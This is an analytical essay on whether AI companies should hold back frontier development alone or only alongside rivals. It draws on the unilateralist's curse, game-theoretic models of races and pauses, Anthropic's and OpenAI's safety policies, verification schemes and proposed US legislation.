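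Many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Joseph Rotblat may be another example of one person being enough. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. Other physicists may have kept quiet too. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and his co-authors credit him with setting off the British bomb project. They think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to confide in them.

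In their mathematical model, several agents each estimate the value of an action whose true value is negative. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its own estimate comes out positive. If *p* is the chance that one agent makes this mistake, and there are *N* agents who err independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose each of five firms has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With twenty firms it is 88%, even though each firm's chance of error is still 10%.

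By the same arithmetic, one firm's refusal may achieve little. If one of the five firms decides never to release the technology, the chance that someone releases it falls from 41% to 34%. If one of the twenty refuses, the chance falls only from 88% to about 86%.

Real firms run similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were all identical, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many firms there were. But firms also want to make money, which probably raises each one's chance of misjudging the danger.

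As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Each agent should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to do this, including sharing evidence and trying to agree. If the agents can't talk, each can correct for the curse privately by asking what it would believe if it knew that it was the most optimistic. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 on a scale where a typical error is 1. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

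The agents can also defer to the group about what to do while keeping their own opinions. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In the five-firm example, a majority vote would wrongly approve a release only if at least three firms made the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%.

It matters who votes, however. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to act only because they judged the action a bad idea and never developed the ability. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who thought frontier models too dangerous to build. Requiring unanimous consent, meanwhile, can block safe technologies. If each of five firms independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe technology dangerous, at least one will veto it 41% of the time.

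Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection to their own principle that a lot of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same objection, and argues that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something.

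Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead. They also think scientists in past centuries deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference, whereas today's scientists win prizes for originality. Their reply seems fair for a technology that could do catastrophic and permanent harm. It is less convincing for leaked documents, because the people who want silence often have something to hide.

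### Whether refusing makes things worse

Some people go further and say a refusal can increase the danger. If the most careful company stops, its customers and researchers may move to companies that take fewer precautions. In the example above, suppose the rival's version does 12 units of harm a month because its safeguards are weaker. If everyone who would have used the careful company's tool uses the rival's from the first day, total harm rises from 240 to 288.

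Anthropic gives this argument as a reason not to promise to pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would "set the pace". Companies that took more care would fall behind and could no longer carry out useful research on safety. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

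Anthropic also claims that it can improve how its competitors behave by taking part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices. When a recruit says he joined because of one of them, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down. After a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

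A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities, is some evidence of copying. In it, OpenAI says it has adopted two kinds of safety report in a way that "parallels" Anthropic's policy. But Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe his own account of recruiting, and the footnote doesn't prove that OpenAI adopted the reports to compete for staff, or that they made any model safer.

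Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the Race to the Top strategy. A company at the front of the field has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He says the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws other companies into both races. He believes Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. If so, getting everyone to adopt them doesn't make up for the extra speed. He also argues that if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to lead. Amodei would reject the description of Anthropic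 as racing, but he concedes both facts that Mowshowitz relies on.

The disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose that without a careful company, the industry would cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 240 in total. If the company's example cuts the industry's harm to 8 units a month but its competition brings the tool out three months earlier, total harm is 27 × 8 = 216. If competition brings the tool out six months earlier, total harm is 30 × 8 = 240, and the gain disappears. Nobody has good measurements of either effect for AI. Mowshowitz also doubts that better practices can make superintelligence safe enough at all, and if he is right, a modest improvement in practices won't make the strategy work.

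Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would give competitors a false impression of how much those practices matter.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

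Both companies' rules take into account that a competitor may supply what they withhold. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with a "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing danger. A more dangerous "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too.

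In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception for cases where another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

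These conditions are stricter than the claim that somebody else would do it. OpenAI can't relax its safeguards just because it expects a rival to be careless; the rival must have acted already. But one careless company could still lead the others to lower their safeguards. Suppose several companies with this clause have safeguards rated 9 out of 10, and an outsider releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. All of them could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the outsider. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this where it would do damage, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition holds.

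The outsider might also fix its safeguards or withdraw its model a month later. Attackers would still have the models of companies that had lowered their standards in response, unless those companies raised them again. OpenAI's framework does not explicitly require this. This concern matters less if the outsider published its weights.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In August it had said it would revise the framework to cover training and release together.

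Anthropic has changed its policy more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. By Anthropic's own account, that commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. The company dropped it on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

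The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic says of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

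Neither of Anthropic's promises applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when people say that refusing is pointless. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up, so it may never have to keep the promise that applies when it is in the lead.

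Anthropic attached conditions to the replaceability argument. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other companies' models already pose, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the decision needs approval from both the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The company also promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from everyone else's. OpenAI's clause obliges the company to stay safer than the developer it is responding to, but Anthropic's rules on this argument have no such requirement.

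In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. If good practices spread because competitors copy them, competitors may copy a retreat too. Anthropic could answer that a promise it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and that saying so in advance is more honest. But the old promise gave employees and critics something definite to hold Anthropic to, which made it harder to break.

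Both companies have slowed down alone, even with these policies in place. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). A company near the front can accept a pause of a few weeks more easily than one long enough for a rival to overtake it, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause that long.

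## The case for holding back on condition that rivals do too

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and on June 4 it offered a conditional one. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set it out in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. They want the world to have the option of slowing or briefly stopping frontier development, so that safety research and society can keep up. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier did so too, and if developers could verify that others around the world had really slowed down.

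Favaro and Clark concede that a single company could pause immediately, but they think a lone pause "accomplishes much less" because it would put a different company in front and would not start the wider discussion they think is missing. They also warn, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does, that a slowdown could help the least cautious developers.

Conditional restraint should appeal to people on both sides of the argument about lone refusals. Once every rival has verifiably stopped, nobody else is ready to supply the technology, so a company that releases it anyway causes all the extra harm itself. The company also can't use lost sales as an excuse, because no competitor is taking its customers. People who believe in a strict duty not to release would welcome the result but dislike the condition, because it leaves a company free to release as soon as one rival does.

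### Why an agreement could last

Suppose two firms have each built the same dangerous model. The table shows both firms' scores for each outcome, with firm A's first. The scores count both profit and safety.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms choose only once, each does better by releasing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival releases. Both therefore release, and each gets 1.

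Real firms face the choice repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Say that each holds back until it sees the other release, and always releases after that. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

A firm that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth

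4 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

So even a rather impatient firm would keep its word if it expected its rival to notice cheating at once.

A cheat gains more if the cheating stays secret. If the rival takes *k* periods to notice, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. With six periods of secrecy, *d* must be at least about 0.83. The first company with a very powerful model might take most of the market. If the lone releaser therefore gets 20 instead of 4, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 17/19, and with six periods of secrecy *d* must be at least about 0.98.

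These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If a period is a month, 0.83 means that a firm must value a payoff one year away at no less than about a ninth of the same payoff today, and 0.98 means about four fifths. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year meets both thresholds. But *d* also has to include the chance that the rivalry will still matter. If the company sees a one-in-four chance each year that somebody will get too far ahead for anyone to punish, the value it puts on a payoff a year away drops to about 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.68, of the same payoff today, which is too low to meet the threshold for the larger prize.

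Recursive self-improvement could therefore make restraint much harder to sustain, since it might both increase the winner's gains and end the rivalry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a one-time game, giving firms less reason to cooperate.

Monitoring can also miss cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) models monitoring as an alarm with some chance of exposing a cheat in each period. If that chance is only 10%, the game with the smaller prize requires a *d* of about 0.83, roughly the same as with six periods of secrecy. False alarms are also harmful, because they lead two honest firms to punish each other. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness can stop one mistake from ruining an agreement, though a firm that forgives too readily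 invites cheating.

### When trust is the only obstacle

Suppose instead that courts or customers punish a lone releaser, so that releasing alone pays 2 rather than 4. A firm that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because 3 beats 2. It still prefers to release if it expects the rival to release. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

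3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or in other words if *p* > 1/2.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each firm will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. In a single round of the original game, no amount of confidence is enough, because releasing is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

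Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five factors that make firms more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in this game. High trust means a high *p*. Shared upside is the 3 that each firm gets if both hold back. Low exposure means a firm loses little if it holds back and its rival doesn't. If that outcome were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the trust a firm needs in the assurance game would fall from one half to one third. Low advantage means releasing alone gains a firm little, as in the change from 4 to 2. Shared downside means both firms do badly if both release.

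Companies and governments can change most of these numbers. Liability for accidents makes it less profitable to release the technology while rivals hold back, and customers who pay more for safe products reward firms that hold back. A close race makes releasing first more tempting, because a small head start is then worth more. A company that visibly trusts its rival more can also give the rival reason to trust it in return, and a loss of trust can spread in the same way.

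Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they want to analyse a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also admit that their model simplifies cooperation. A real firm can hold back a little or a lot, it may break an agreement by accident, and its rival may not be able to tell whether it has.

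### When the danger is shared

Firms that care only about profit can still have reason to slow down together if a disaster would ruin them all. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) imagine two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

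If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and the firms pace themselves. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and the firms are more patient. But racing may remain stable even when safety can advance almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

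Conditional restraint therefore depends on the firms believing that the danger is real. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) give some idea of how large it must be. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always take the unsafe option can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that the risk they have built up doesn't make them lose their winnings. Safety is better for both only if that risk is above 9/68, or about 13%. A company that thinks the risk is 5% would expect a joint pause to leave everybody worse off, so it would refuse one even if it trusted its rivals to comply.

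### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A lower safety level therefore makes a team more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

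How much the teams skimp depends partly on their enmity, the model's term for how much a team minds somebody else succeeding. The table gives the probability of a disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for teams whose abilities range from 0 to 2 and who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
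|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins. With five evenly matched teams, each wins one time in five, so each has less to lose by cutting corners than it would against a single rival. Extra teams therefore usually add to the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

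Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' abilities made the race more dangerous. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nobody's ability, including its own, can't react to a rival's progress. When enmity is low and ability matters little, however, it can be safer for everyone to know everyone's ability than for each team to know only its own.

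This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing becomes harder when a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both results can be right. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team sets its safety level once, and nobody can make an agreement or punish a breach, so the information only shows how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same information also exposes cheating. An agreement might get most of the benefit without the danger if inspectors told each company whether its rivals were complying, but not how good their models were.

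### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Also in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which failed safety tests, rather than a date, determine who stops and when.

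Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the scheme in five steps. First, outsiders or the developers themselves test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model proves able to plan attacks on power grids, for example, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish the related research. The other developers then learn of the failure. They also pause work on similar models and withhold related research. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put precautions in place, and the companies resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

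This scheme has a clear advantage over a six-month pause for everybody. Companies stop work on a particular kind of model because they have evidence against it, and they know what they must do before they can resume. But because a failed test halts a company's work, the company may test less thoroughly or argue that a borderline result was a pass. Its competitors will want a narrow definition of a "similar" model, so that theirs fall outside it.

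Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ in how far they bind the companies. In the voluntary version, companies promise nothing and face only public pressure to pause. In the second, they sign a contract with one another to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures, and to pause until they meet the thresholds. In the third, each company makes its own agreement with the same outside auditor, who tests everyone's models and tells the others to pause when one fails. In the last, the law requires them to pause.

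An outside auditor makes it harder for companies to go easy on themselves, provided it chooses the tests and they can't easily replace it. A contract or a law can also penalize cheating, which reduces the gain from releasing alone. The voluntary version has neither advantage and relies on each company expecting the others to retaliate, which works only if they can see what it is doing. But the contract is the version most likely to break antitrust law.

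### What an agreement has to settle

Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The companies also need a way to verify that everyone has stopped.

A trigger can be a date, a test result or a capability. Everyone can see when a date arrives, but it may come too early or too late. A capability such as automating AI research is closer to the danger, but companies can argue about whether a model has it, especially if people still do half the work.

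A company deciding whether to join will care just as much about when the pause ends. If the pause lasts until researchers have proved that a model is safe, it may never end, and companies will expect one another to leave early. A fixed end date avoids this, but the danger may be no smaller when that date arrives. The parties could set a date and extend the pause only if an independent panel finds the safety work unfinished.

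It would be awkward to let the companies themselves judge when the pause should end. The leader may want to prolong it to keep its lead, while a company with a new model ready to sell will want it to end. An auditor or a government has less at stake commercially, but would depend on the companies for much of its technical knowledge.

How hard it is to verify an agreement depends on what the companies have agreed not to do. If they have only agreed not to put a model on general sale, competitors can check by looking at the market. A company could still use the model internally or give it quietly to a few customers, but it couldn't sell to the mass market in secret. The June promise also covers development, which Favaro and Clark call much harder to check because training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use equipment with many other purposes.

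Inspectors could count a company's chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspections can't leave out small data centres, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips, and developers can combine several small sites for one large job. One promising idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would block large training runs but still let companies use the chips to answer customers' questions. The idea has many drawbacks, and a superintelligent AI could probably get around most such measures.

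In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Brundage and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways for governments to check compliance, so that one can catch what another misses. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. But they say the technical parts still need a lot of research before anyone could use them with confidence.

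Even perfect control of chips would leave research on algorithms unrestricted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether limits on such research are being followed, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. For instance, an inspector who reads a company's training code could learn its most valuable secrets.

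A pause may also become harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power. The later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it can catch up, and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it resumed at the start of the pause, but under six months if it resumed after two years.

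Each country then needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, after 18.9 months in the example. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens after 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause is unsustainable from the start. Verified safety research by both sides during the pause extends the 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes cooperating worth more. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that a long pause should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

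Favaro and Clark point out that countries have verified restraint before, for example under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But building the equipment and trust took decades, and they don't think AI developers have that long.

### Whether everyone can simply wait

A promise to hold back if rivals do too commits nobody to going first. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026)). Anthropic made its conditional promise in June, and in September, as Berkowitz reported, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace. If two companies each promise to hold back provided the other does, they can keep their promises either by both holding back or by both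 carrying on as before.

A vague condition makes waiting even easier. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Felstead notes that OpenAI has not said which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. A competitor can't know whether it has met the condition, so it can't hold OpenAI to the promise.

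The companies could avoid the problem of going first by signing an agreement that takes effect only when every company named in it has joined. The employees' letter of July 2026 similarly calls for tools that would hold every company to the same rules "at the same time", according to Fortune (2026). Any named company could block the agreement by refusing to sign, but if the agreement leaves out a company that is close to the frontier, the others may not think it is worth joining.

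One firm could also hold back for a short time and see whether the others follow. In the original game, both firms get 1 in each period while they race. A firm that holds back alone for one period gets 0, so it loses 1. If its rival then joins in for good, the firm gains 2 in every later period, which is worth 2*d* / (1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.9 that is 18, so on average the firm does better by going first than by waiting if its rival has more than a 1 in 18 chance of following.

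A firm has a better excuse for waiting on its rivals if falling behind is hard to reverse. If pausing alone for one period set the firm back 11 instead of 1, the rival would have to be at least 61% likely to follow for pausing first to be worthwhile. So the objection to conditional promises is strongest for short pauses and weaker for pauses long enough to make a company lose its lead. A company could offer a series of short pauses, each a little longer than the last, and stop if nobody joined in.

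Anthropic's promise could be sincere and still have no effect, because the systems needed to verify a pause don't exist yet. The company also had commercial reasons to sound responsible. Fortune (2026) noted that it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it made the offer, and an industry-wide pause could preserve the position of whichever company was ahead. But Anthropic also committed to researching verification and to bringing other companies and policymakers together to discuss coordination, and it can do both before any rival stops. It could also say which developers count as near the frontier and what evidence of a pause it would accept, so that a rival that wanted to take up the offer would know what to do.

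## The case against leaving restraint to the companies

A law could stop every American AI developer on the same day, so no company would have to go first or rely on its rivals' promises. Even Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, wrote in November 2026 that self-regulation can't be the whole answer, since a single company that didn't restrain itself could endanger everyone, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

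Other people object to the slowdown no matter who orders it. They argue that China won't stop, and some suspect the biggest companies want rules that would keep newcomers out.

### What a law can do that a promise can't

In the earlier example, two firms each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release, while a firm that releases alone scores 4 and its rival 0. Suppose a law imposes a penalty of *F* points on any firm that releases, and the authorities have a probability *q* of catching it. A firm that releases then scores 4 − *qF* on average if its rival holds back, and 1 − *qF* if its rival also releases. Holding back would score 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is the better choice in both if the expected penalty, *qF*, is above 1, and neither firm has to trust the other.

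If releasing alone would bring in 20 points instead of 4, the expected penalty has to exceed 17. With a one-in-ten chance of catching the firm, the penalty itself would have to exceed 170. A fine that large may not work, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawmakers would then have to catch offenders more often or threaten executives with prison.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

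Anthropic's conduct suggests how much a law might add. Amodei, its chief executive, wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) connects the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

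A law would also give the decision to people whom voters can remove. Supporters of a ban say chief executives must not "write their own rules" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). This argument holds even if the executives are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race he complains about. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. According to Berkowitz, Sam Altman did delay OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

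Elected governments can also use this power badly. Many security specialists thought the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models hurt defenders more than attackers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the strictest proposal in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such systems.

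The proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

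Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar justify their bill to ban artificial superintelligence partly by the companies' broken promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to halt if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and says none of them took meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused part of its training that summer. But Anthropic had dropped its promise in February, which supports the sponsors' view that such promises are unreliable.

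The bill's wording is very broad, because it also bans any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the ability to deceive humans and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Casar says it would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs from the technology. The bill could outlaw the leading companies' models without pausing all AI if weaker models stayed legal.

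Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This could be hard on developers, who often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. But a law that punished only intentional violations would reward companies for not finding out what their models can do.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

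### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants legislation that applies only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process so that officials don't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. The law would also require embedded evaluators, which a White House accord with AI companies already encourages.

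His fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which the 60-to-90-day wait is meant to impose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A waiting period would stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Anthropic's 14-day version still lets staff use the new model for safety and security research.

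The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models might be enough for self-improvement to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay. Both figures overstate the time gained, because people can keep improving AI with older models while they wait.

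Finally, Amodei would have an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In September he had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. In *AI*, a newsletter article about the essay, Parekh (2026) notes that this power, combined with the power to block training runs, would come close to requiring a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits in an essay published the same day, but they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

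### Where the two plans conflict

Both plans would let the government stop a company from releasing a model. They differ most on AI that can do AI research. Sanders and Casar would make it a crime to possess such a system, while Amodei would let companies use it to work on its successor after two or three months.

They also disagree about what happens while officials write the rules. The bill would stop advanced development first. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would also limit any slowdown to what the lead over China allows, whereas the bill would pause American development before any international agreement exists.

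These differences mostly come from a disagreement about whether people can learn to control superintelligence. If they can't, a ban makes sense, because a waiting period only postpones the disaster. But if safety research can catch up, a permanent ban gives up enormous benefits for little reason. A legislator who is unsure might start by restraining AI self-improvement, which is the aim of both Casar's narrower bill and Amodei's speed limit.

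### The cost of slowing down

Amodei himself provides much of the case against delay. In his September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later.

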